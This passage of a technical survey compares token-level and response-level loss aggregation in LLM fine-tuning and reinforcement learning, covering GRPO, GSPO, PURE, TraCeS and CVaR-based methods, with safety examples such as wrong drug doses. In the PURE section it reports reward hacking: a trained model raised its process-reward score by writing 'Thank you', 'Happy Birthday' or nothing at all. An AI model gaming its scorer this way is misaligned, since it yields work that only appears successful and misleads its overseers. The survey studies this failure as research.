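Dropping random tokens shouldn't make a model safer, so the 65.0 suggests that smaller differences on Llama-3 are unreliable. TOSS's advantage is larger and appears on both models. When Li and colleagues dropped the same share of tokens from every example, instead of ranking all tokens together, safety was much worse. They explain that harmful examples contain disproportionately many harmful tokens, which suggests that the damage in each example came from more than one or two words.

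In their study of wrong medical advice, Masud and Parvez left out a much larger share of tokens, 40%, or about 24 of the 60 in an average answer. They did not test whether a smaller share would have been enough. Masking these tokens cut misaligned answers 23-fold in the Llama model described earlier and 36-fold in a Qwen model, where the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Masking the same share of tokens at random left the Qwen model's rate at 6.4%.

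The exact improvement factors are sensitive to small changes in the counts. In the Qwen test, 36 of 800 answers were misaligned after full training and one after masking, so one more misaligned answer after masking would have halved the improvement from 36-fold to 18-fold. Both models were small, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Masking the tokens with the largest log-ratios removed more of the training signal than masking the same number at random, because those tokens tend to be ones that the original model found surprising. The masked Llama model may therefore have become less misaligned partly because it learned less from the bad advice. Its perplexity on unseen bad advice was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full training (higher perplexity means worse prediction). But much of the difference was in words of assurance. Perplexity was 3.7 times as high as with the random mask on those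 words but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms, so the model had still learned much of the medical vocabulary.

TOSS and the medical study both use cross-entropy, so their results concern which tokens to train on, not the order of aggregation. However, Masud and Parvez rank tokens by their log-ratios after fine-tuning, and as those log-ratios grew, a step-first brake with the same beta at every position would reduce the weights of many of the same tokens. The brake needs only the original model, unlike the mask, which requires a model that has already learned the bad behaviour. But the brake starts to work only after a token's log-ratio has grown, and in the tests on Samsum that was too late.

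## Clipping per token or per response in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also limits how far a token's log-ratio can move, but its standard methods apply the limit suddenly rather than gradually. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or a reward model scores each one, and training raises the probability of tokens in good responses and lowers the probability of tokens in bad ones. The cutoff can apply to each token or once to the whole response, and since 2025 researchers have compared the two on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

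### The probability ratio and the clip

Generating responses is slow, so trainers usually produce a large batch, split it into several smaller ones and update the model after each. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the remaining responses. A token's probability ratio measures the gap:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = e^{r_t}$$

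Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the responses. It replaces the frozen reference model in the log-ratio $r_t$ and changes with every new large batch. Multiplying a token's gradient by $\rho_t$ is a form of importance sampling, which gives a sample more weight if the current model is more likely to produce it than the old one was.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gives each response an advantage $A$. This is the response's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation. Every token in the response has the same advantage, and GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

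$$f(r_t) = \min\big(e^{r_t} A,\ \mathrm{clip}(e^{r_t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest limit. If the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, $f$ is constant, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed clipping whole responses instead. Their method, GSPO, averages the log-ratios, exponentiates the average and clips once:

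$$f\!\left(\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_T}{T}\right)$$

GRPO is therefore a step-first loss, and GSPO is a mean-first loss. In the paper's experiments, GRPO's clipping range for a token was 0.8 to 1.27, while GSPO's range for a response was only 0.9997 to 1.0004.

### Three 1,000-token responses

Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a positive advantage, and the upper clipping limits are 1.2 per token for GRPO and 1.0004 per response for GSPO. GRPO then clips a token when its log-ratio exceeds 0.18, while GSPO clips the whole response when its tokens' log-ratios add up to more than about 0.4.

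| Log-ratios | GRPO drops | GSPO drops |
|---|---|---|
| One token at +2, the rest at 0 | That token | All 1,000 tokens |
| Every token at +0.0005 | Nothing | All 1,000 tokens |
| One token at +2, the rest at −0.002 | That token | Nothing |

In the first response, the outlier's ratio is 7.4, far above GRPO's limit. The outlier also raises the average log-ratio to 0.002, which is enough to exclude the other 999 tokens from GSPO's update. In the second, no single token has changed noticeably, but the whole response has become 65% more likely. In the third, small decreases in the probabilities of the other 999 tokens cancel the outlier's increase, so the average log-ratio is almost exactly zero and GSPO keeps raising the probability of a token that is already seven times as likely as before.

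Dilution also affects GSPO, where one token at +2 pushes a response over the limit only if the response has fewer than about 5,000 tokens. *ReSPO* (2026) objects more generally that dividing by length introduces a length-dependent bias. Zheng and colleagues included the division because, without it, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio of the whole response fluctuate wildly.

Neither method penalises the outlier in any of these cases. Clipping is a saturating function, so with a positive advantage a token at +2 and a token at +10 both get a gradient of zero. If a reward model gives a high score to an answer with a wrong dose, clipping stops the update from raising the probability of "50" any further but doesn't lower it. The protection is also temporary, because the next large batch comes from the updated model and every ratio starts again at 1. If the ratio reached exactly its limit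 of 1.2 in each batch, the probability of "50" could still rise from 0.04 to 0.80 in 17 batches.

The ratio is a rather poor measure of how much the model has changed, and a large ratio isn't a sign of harm. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives two examples. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although the model would still almost never write it. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside GRPO's usual clipping range, although the model now writes something else a fifth of the time. DPPO, a method from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the ratio with a measure of how far the probabilities have moved, but still applies it to each token separately.

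### Negative advantages

The minimum in $f$ makes clipping one-sided. For a bad response, whose advantage is negative, the update drops a token once its ratio has fallen below the lower limit, but a ratio above the upper limit stays in the update at full size. The warfarin tokens from earlier illustrate all four combinations. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has become 20 times more likely (a log-ratio of +3.0) or 20 times less likely (−3.0), and the rest have not changed. With lower limits of 0.8 and 0.9997, the weights are as follows, where 1 is the weight at the start of the batch:

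| Response | Changed token | GRPO: that token | GRPO: each other token | GSPO: every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "50", boosted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | "5", collapsed | 0.05 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Bad | "50", boosted | 20 | 1 | 1.003 |
| Bad | "5", collapsed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, GRPO pushes a boosted token in a bad response down 20 times as hard as its neighbours. The weight grows exponentially with the log-ratio, as it would under an exponential loss. An advocate of judging tokens separately would hope for this behaviour.

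The second row is the reverse. When the probability of the right dose has collapsed in a good response, GRPO gives that token a twentieth of the normal weight, while GSPO gives it almost the full weight. Importance sampling reduces the weight by design, because the current model would rarely write that token. As a result, a step-first loss can give too little weight to the token that most needs correcting. The safety argument relies on a function like the logistic one, which is steepest where a good token has lost probability, whereas $e^{r}$ is flattest there.

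In the last row, a drop in one token's probability stops GSPO from suppressing the rest of a bad response, at least until the next large batch. The same can happen with NPO in unlearning.

The large weights in the third row can also be harmful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the software used to generate responses and the software used to train the model often compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A large ratio may therefore be a numerical artefact, and when the advantage is negative, nothing limits the resulting gradient. Some trainers add a second cap for this reason. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, kept ratios between 0.5 and 10 for all the methods they compared.

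Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found that negative advantages destabilise training more than positive ones. They explain that lowering one token's logit shifts probability to the other tokens in the vocabulary, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, most of them irrelevant. Training was most stable when they made the weights of tokens in bad responses fall off slightly faster than those in good responses, and least stable when they made them fall off slightly slower.

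### The evidence for clipping whole responses

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, so it learned from fewer, yet it reached higher training rewards and better scores on maths and programming for the same compute. They had tuned GRPO's clipping limits carefully, and adjusting the limits did not remove the hundredfold difference.

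"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so the importance ratio adds noise instead of correcting for the change in the model. This noise builds up over long responses. The paper concludes that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which here is the whole response.

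This problem is worse in the mixture-of-experts model used in the experiments, which runs only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different, so token probabilities changed sharply even where the model had learned little. GRPO needed Routing Replay, a workaround that reuses the old choice of experts. GSPO did not need it because these changes largely average out over a response.

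The experiment changes two things, since GSPO uses the response's ratio both to weight the gradient and to decide what to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) separated them by removing the weights and keeping the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the clipping seems to be what matters. This is unsurprising with limits as tight as GSPO's, because any good response that isn't clipped has a weight of at most 1.0004.

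A few months after the GSPO paper, the same team at Alibaba softened its theoretical objection to GRPO. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and expand the ratio of the whole response:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

The right-hand side treats the tokens separately, so a token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. The approximation is good as long as the current model stays close to the one that generated the data. For the second 1,000-token response above, the exact ratio is 1.65 and the approximation gives 1.50. In the paper's experiments, the basic token-level method with importance weights was the most stable choice when the model learned only from fresh responses. Reusing each batch for several updates made the data out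 of date, and the method then needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable.

Other groups have found advantages in clipping whole responses. *ARLArena* (2026), a comparison of methods for training agents over many turns, calls this kind of clipping a key factor for stability because it suppresses outlier tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that GSPO reached a substantially higher final reward than DAPO, a descendant of GRPO that clips each token.

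But CISPO, which works on individual tokens, did slightly better than GSPO in the same comparison. CISPO caps a token's importance weight without removing its gradient, so a token at +2 in a good response gets the capped weight instead of zero. This suggests that part of GRPO's disadvantage comes from dropping tokens, which a trainer can fix without clipping per response.

### What one ratio per response hides

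Min, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* that GSPO's single ratio per response does not separate the contributions of individual tokens, which matters in reasoning because a few critical tokens often decide the result. They are right, but GRPO does little better. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its ratios, like log-ratios in general, do not measure how much a token contributed to the answer.

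The all-or-nothing cutoff is a more practical problem. Gao and colleagues note that when a few tokens push a response over GSPO's limit, the many tokens that have barely changed also drop out of the update. Cai and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that large local changes can cancel in the average, so they stay in the update, as in the third response above.

Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average change can guarantee a limit on the worst one. Their proof imagines a piece of text that the model writes with probability $p$, after which its next-token distribution has a KL divergence of 1 from the old model's. Everywhere else the two models agree. The expected total divergence is then $p$, which can be as small as one likes while the maximum stays at 1. Trust region masking, their remedy, drops the whole response if the divergence at any position exceeds a threshold. If the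 outlier at +2 exceeds it and the other tokens don't, this rule removes the first and third 1,000-token responses and keeps the second. That still gives a bad token a veto over learning from the response, not a penalty. (Rewards based on a minimum over steps, by contrast, can make the worst step count against the response.)

### Between the token and the response

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 were designed to keep GSPO's stability while discarding less. In SAPO, Gao and colleagues replace the cutoff with a smooth gate on each token. A token at +2 in a good response keeps about 5% of its normal weight, and its neighbours are unaffected. On another fine-tuned version of the same 30-billion-parameter base model, GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay both collapsed early, while SAPO lasted longer and scored higher. GSPO had trained stably throughout in the team's earlier paper, so its stability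 evidently depends on details other than where the clip is applied.

DHPO, the method of Min and colleagues, clips the token's ratio and the response's ratio separately, then mixes them. With an equal mix and the clipping limits from the 1,000-token example, the outlier in the first response gets no weight and the other tokens get half their normal weight. In the third response, the outlier gets half its normal weight and the other tokens get nearly all of theirs. A second version relies more on the token's ratio where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its predictions.

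Another use of entropy is to divide a response into segments. Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, start a new segment after a peak in entropy and give each segment its own averaged and clipped ratio, so an outlier can remove its segment without removing the whole response. On AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each of 30 competition problems, a small Qwen model trained this way gave about 20 correct answers out of 240 (8.3%), compared with 14 (5.8%) for GSPO and 11 (4.6%) for GRPO. The HISPO model also wrote longer responses, and Lai-Dang and Shin caution that segmentation may not have caused the gain.

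*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups tokens with similar entropy wherever they occur in the response, and allows uncertain groups to move further before clipping them. In TAPO, Cai and colleagues use an average that runs from the start of the response to the current token, so an outlier at token 500 cannot affect the first 499. TAPO also tightens the clipping limits from 0.2 at the first token to GSPO's values at the end. Using GRPO's wide limits at every position made training unstable, while using GSPO's narrow limits throughout made the model quickly lose variety in its output and improve more slowly.

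The table gives average maths scores from three of these papers. Each compares its own method with the same alternatives:

| Paper and model | GRPO or DAPO | GSPO | CISPO | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.7 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Sheng and colleagues, Qwen3 30B | 33.2 | 33.4 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

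The new methods beat GSPO by 5 to 9 points, but this doesn't prove that an intermediate unit is best. CISPO, which works purely on tokens, comes within 1.5 points of the winner in the first two rows. It does badly in the third, but two other token-level methods do well in the same experiments. DPPO scored 39.0, and RIPO, which also changes how clipping measures distance, scored 40.5. How a method measures and limits change seems to matter at least as much as whether it does so per token or per response. GSPO ranges from no better than token-level clipping to 7 points ahead of it, depending on the model and set-up.

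In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) keep one ratio per response but replace the average log-ratio with a robust estimate that a few extreme tokens barely affect. Combined with a similar treatment of extreme rewards, this improved on GSPO in maths, summarisation and tool use. The method also goes further in treating outliers as noise. In the first 1,000-token response, the robust estimate would stay near zero, so the response would remain in the update and training would continue to raise the probability of the token at +2. That is sensible if the outlier comes from a change of experts, but wrong if it is a dangerous instruction that the reward model missed.

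All of these experiments measure stability or task performance, and none counts rare, severe errors. They are therefore much more useful for learning how to keep training from collapsing than how to prevent an error like a wrong dose.

### Averaging over tokens or over responses

GRPO and DAPO also differ in how they average a batch, and descriptions of "token-level" losses often run this together with clipping. As *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains, the two common rules add up the same clipped token terms and differ only in how they weight them. With $G$ responses, a token in response $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens, gets the weight

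$$\text{token mean:}\ \ \frac{1}{T_1 + \dots + T_G} \qquad\quad \text{response mean:}\ \ \frac{1}{G\,T_i}$$

These weights are constants that multiply the clipped terms, so neither rule applies a nonlinearity or changes which tokens the clip drops, but the weights do change how much each token counts. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the response mean gives each token a weight of 0.005 in the short response and 0.0005 in the long one. The token mean gives every token about 0.0009. Switching from the response mean to the token mean therefore makes a fatal token in the long response count nearly twice as much, and one in the short response count less than a fifth as much.

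*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. It uses the token mean because averaging by response would weaken the gradient on each token of the long answers given to the hardest problems. *EviRover* (2026) argues against the token mean for training agents, because a few very long responses can dominate the update. The token mean also upsets the balance between good and bad responses. If the short response above has an advantage of +1 and the long one −1, their total weights cancel under the response mean but are +0.09 and −0.91 under the token mean.

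*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested the averaging rule separately from the type of loss. A third option, which gives every prompt equal weight, achieved the best final performance.

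## Replacing the sum with a minimum, a product or a tail-risk measure

GRPO and GSPO give every token of a response the same advantage. Other methods score each step, usually a line of reasoning, and then combine the scores. The right way to combine them depends on how harm in individual steps affects the whole response. If a response is as bad as its worst step, the combined score should be the minimum. If it is safe only when every step is safe, the score should be the product of the steps' probabilities of being safe. If small faults accumulate, it should be the sum.

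### One set of scores under each rule

Suppose a scorer gives each step a probability of being safe. One ten-step response has one step at 0.10 and nine at 0.99, while another has all ten at 0.80.

| Rule | One bad step | Ten doubtful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.01 | 8.00 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.091 | 0.107 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
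| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The response with the bad step scores better under the sum but much worse under the minimum. Under the product, the two responses score almost the same, because ten separate 20% risks are together about as dangerous as one 90% risk.

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$\log \prod_t p_t = \sum_t \log p_t$$

The product therefore already applies a nonlinearity to each step before adding. The plain step-first logistic loss is the same product rule with $\sigma(\beta r_t)$ in place of $p_t$.

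The soft minimum lies between the average and the minimum:

$$m_\tau = -\tau \log\!\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} e^{-p_t/\tau} \right)$$

As the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero, $m_\tau$ approaches the lowest score, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the average. Its derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{e^{-p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/\tau}}$$

which is that step's share of the gradient. The bad step's share is 10% under the average, 21% at temperature 1 and 99.9% at temperature 0.1. Under the logarithm of the product it is 52%. A soft minimum can therefore prevent dilution, which the logistic curve cannot.

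The minimum is 0.80 whether one step is doubtful or all ten are, so it would miss a response that is slightly manipulative throughout. The product does count accumulated risk, but only if each $p_t$ is the probability that a step is safe given that the earlier steps were safe. If the same doubt lowers the scores of ten consecutive lines, the product counts it ten times.

### How PURE assigns credit

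A process reward model is a trained scorer that reads a solution and rates each step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on human judgements of mathematical reasoning and used it to reward a language model. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $s_t$ is the score of step $t$ and step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit is

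$$G_t = \begin{cases} s_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame because they can't change the minimum. Earlier steps share the blame because they led the model to the worst one.

To implement this without rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each score by a softmax weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$s_t^* = \frac{e^{-s_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}\, s_t$$

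At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum.

The paper illustrates the difference with a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are planning, and the scorer gives negative scores to steps 5, 7, 8 and 9. The last column applies the same formula at the training temperature. All the credits omit the baseline that training subtracts.

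| Step | Score | Summed credit | PURE, temperature 1 | PURE, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

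Summing gives the planning steps a large reward even though the solution is wrong. A model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. PURE gives every step of the wrong solution negative credit.

In the paper's illustration, which uses temperature 1, the first wrong step gets the most blame. At the training temperature of 0.1, the four correct steps before it get just as much. So the minimum is good at keeping other steps from outweighing a bad one, but it doesn't separate the bad step from the correct ones before it. As with DPO, that separation has to come from comparing responses, and PURE generates eight for each problem.

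### What the minimum achieved in training

With summed rewards, training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average rose to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on verified final answers alone. On one test, runs with process rewards and the minimum matched the accuracy of training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps.

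The best average, 53.3, came from combining process rewards with verified answers for a tenth of the problems. Almost all of the improvement over either kind of reward alone comes from one small contest set, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the averages were 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for process rewards and 45.3 for verified answers.

PURE changes both how step scores are combined and the range of the result, so the collapse doesn't prove that summing is the wrong rule. A sum can grow with the number of steps, whereas a minimum stays within the range of a single score. Cheng and colleagues give this smaller range as one reason for the stability. An average of the step scores has the same limited range, so training on averages would help separate the effect of the range from the effect of taking the minimum.

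The scores also differ from log-ratios because a process reward model scores whether a step is correct, so it can in principle catch a hidden token whose probability training never changed. A minimum over log-ratios would pick out the token that had lost the most probability, which might be a line break. PURE's results therefore support using the minimum with learned step scores but provide little evidence about losses like DPO.

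The minimum also did not stop the model from exploiting the scorer. In every run that used only process rewards, the model eventually raised its reward while solving fewer problems. In the 7-billion-parameter run, this happened at step 270. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer gave such lines high marks because it reads from left to right and had no access to what came after them, so it could not take the missing solution into account.

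This failure matters for safety because a response that leaves out everything difficult has no bad step, so a minimum over what the model wrote can't detect omissions such as a missing blood test. Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to the scorer's design, and adding the verified answers greatly reduced it.

### Earlier comparisons, and where the minimum lost

Researchers first used these rules to choose among finished solutions. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found that the minimum and the product of step scores did about equally well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues compared seven rules, including the average, the maximum and the last step's score. The minimum worked well when they kept only the highest-scoring solution. The product worked better in weighted voting, which picks the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

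One of their examples asks how long a hallway is if a robot crosses it in 90 seconds and takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave the wrong answer, 36 metres, and 99 gave the right one, 10 metres. The weights added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so the right answer won. In one of the wrong solutions, the scores of several doubtful steps multiplied to 0.000067.

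Using the last step's score worked poorly with scorers trained on human step labels but much better with scorers trained on labels derived from final answers. In the latter case, the last score may already summarise the whole solution, so combining it with earlier scores would add less.

The minimum did badly in an early training experiment. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. The minimum and the average both lowered accuracy on school maths problems, and the maximum raised it most. On harder competition problems, all four rules lowered accuracy, while a scorer that judged the whole solution raised it. This ranking may not carry over to stronger models, because the ones tested were weak. In a side experiment with the product, none solved more than 2.6% of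 either problem set.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) addressed the question for individual tokens in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. They learned a reward for each token by combining the rewards over a text and fitting the result to rankings of whole texts. They then trained models to summarise news, or to write five-token prompts that help another model classify text. The first two columns measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the others give classification accuracy.

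| Rule | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 | same as average | same as average | same as average |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 |

The average performed best on summaries, with the soft minimum close behind. The soft maximum performed best on two of the three prompt tasks, though the differences on prompts are within about one standard deviation. Yang and colleagues suggest that one key word can make a good prompt but not a good summary.

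The soft minimum in this experiment also behaved more like an average than a minimum. The temperature was 2, which is high for token rewards between 0 and 1. For texts of equal length, the rule therefore differs from an average by at most about 0.06, apart from a constant. The formula also adds the exponentials without dividing by the number of tokens. If every token has reward $a$, the result is proportional to $a - 2\log T$. Doubling a text's length lowers this expression by 1.39, which is more than the entire range of the rewards. The rule is therefore strongly biased towards short texts, although the paper describes it as unaffected by length. The soft maximum has the opposite bias.

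The minimum's most general weakness is that it depends on a single score, which may be wrong. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 1% of good steps. A flawless ten-step answer then has a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong low score, and a flawless 100-step answer has a 63% chance. Under the minimum, one such error gives the whole answer a low score. By contrast, the average of 100 scores would fall by less than 0.01 if one of them dropped from 0.99 to 0.10.

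Current scorers make far more mistakes than that. PURE's scorer got 57.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step, slightly above the best result the test's creators had reported. A soft minimum with a moderate temperature is a reasonable compromise, because it gives the lowest score extra weight while still counting the others.

### Learning step violations from whole-response labels

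The product rule needs a safety probability for each step, but people usually label only the outcome. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns these probabilities for simulated robots from labels that record whether a run, or the first part of one, stayed within acceptable limits. The learner is given neither the rule that defines a violation nor the limit.

A network reads the run and gives each step a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The probability that no violation has happened yet is

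$$P = \prod_t q_t = e^{-(c_1 + \dots + c_T)}, \qquad c_t = -\log q_t$$

A factor near 1 means the step adds little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means safety drops sharply. The researchers train the network with ordinary cross-entropy to make $P$ high for accepted runs and low for rejected ones.

This is a sum-first loss in the step costs $c_t$. For an accepted run the loss is $c_1 + \dots + c_T$, and for a rejected run it is $-\log(1 - e^{-(c_1 + \dots + c_T)})$. Both depend only on the total, so within a run the gradient is the same for every step's cost. The network therefore has to learn from many runs which steps occur mostly in rejected ones. Labels on partial runs also help locate the violation. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened in between.

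Good steps still can't compensate for a bad one, because no cost can be negative. A step with $c_t = 5$ keeps $P$ below 0.7%, however good the other steps are. DPO's log-ratios can take either sign, so they do allow compensation. Restricting the sign of each term therefore prevents compensation without moving the nonlinearity inside the sum.

Low and colleagues then use the learned costs to train a controller. They want at least 90% of its runs to be acceptable, so they require the average total cost to stay below $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, this is stricter than requiring an average $P$ of 0.9, and a few terrible runs count for more than they would in the average probability. If 95% of runs have $P = 1$ and 5% have $P = 0.01$, the average $P$ of 0.95 would pass, but the average cost of 0.23 exceeds the limit.

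In the eight main tasks, a violation meant a total true cost above 25. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all eight. A simpler method with the same information averaged above 25 on five, and averaged 284 on one of them. TraCeS also needed fewer labelled runs in every task. The learned costs tended to peak near the moment the true total crossed the limit.

That peak is less helpful than it seems, because the true harm in these tasks is a sum of small costs, and the step that crosses the limit may be no worse than the ones before it. Low and colleagues caution that the learned costs are training signals and do not recover the hidden true costs.

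The method also assumes that nothing can undo a violation. That fits a deleted home directory, but not a chatbot that writes the wrong dose, 50 mg, and corrects itself in the next sentence. None of the experiments used a language model, but the set-up matches the problem of finding a catastrophic token from a label on the whole response, and language researchers could test the method fairly directly.

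### Applying a risk measure once or at every step

The scores so far apply to text the model has already written. Before it writes, the outcome is uncertain, and a trainer may care most about the worst possibilities. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, so $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the average of the worst 10%. Optimizing CVaR targets harm that is rare across responses, rather than an error concentrated within one response.

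A response with several steps raises the order question again. For two steps with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the choices are

$$\text{static: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_1 + R_2\big], \qquad \text{nested: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_2]\big]$$

The inner CVaR in the nested version depends on what happened in step 1. If $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the nested and non-nested versions agree, as the two orders of aggregation do for a linear function.

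Two hypothetical models are equally dangerous to patients because each gives a fatal warfarin dose in 1% of its answers. A fatal answer scores −100 and any other answer scores 0. The first model writes "50" instead of "5" with probability 1%. The second begins to describe a high starting dose in 10% of answers, and a tenth of those answers turn out to be fatal.

Static CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ is −10 for both models, because fatal answers make up a tenth of the worst 10% of answers. Nested CVaR is also −10 for the first model. The second model has a 10% chance of beginning to describe a high dose. Once it has, the worst 10% of continuations are all fatal, so the CVaR at that point is −100. The 10% chance of getting there fills the entire tail at the first step, so the second model's nested CVaR is −100.

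Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, note that nested measures are not "law-invariant", meaning that they can assign different values to the same distribution of final outcomes. In this example, the nested measure penalises the second model ten times as heavily only because its risk arises in two stages. The heavier penalty could be useful to a monitor that can intervene after the first stage, but it is wrong as a measure of harm to patients.

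Nesting also becomes more pessimistic as harmless-looking steps accumulate. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which each stage has a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the nested value of one stage is −1, so the nested value of four stages is −4. The static value of four stages is +0.88, because losing several times in a row is rare. A nested measure over hundreds of tokens could therefore give a long answer a very low value even when the total is almost certain to be good.

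Nested measures can be less conservative than static ones, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as more conservative. Another of Gagne and Dayan's examples gives a reward of 1 for surviving a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of death. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nesting treats that 5% as 50% at every step, so the value of two steps is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The static value is 0.025, because the 9.75% chance of dying in either step fills nearly all of the worst 10%.

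Researchers use nested measures partly because they are easier to compute, working backwards from the last step. With a static measure, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. That dependence is less of a drawback for language models, which condition on the whole preceding text anyway.

Preference data also raises the question of whether nested risk makes sense, since people compare whole responses and provide no step rewards. Zhao and colleagues solve this by assigning the total reward at the end and working backwards over every possible history. They prove bounds on how much their algorithm loses while it learns, and the nested bound grows with $1/\sqrt{\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the probability of visiting the rarest reachable situation. If that probability is one in 10,000, the factor is 100. The static bound has no such factor. Learning a nested objective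 may therefore be hardest when the dangerous situation is rare.

### Ra-DPO's token-level risk

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, bring this idea into preference training. Their method, Ra-DPO, takes TDPO's KL term $k_t$, an average over possible next tokens, and puts a risk measure in its place:

$$k_t^{\text{risk}} = \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left( \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid y_{<t})} \right)$$

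Here $\Phi$ is CVaR or a similar measure. Despite the word "nested" in the title, the final loss is sum-first, like TDPO's.

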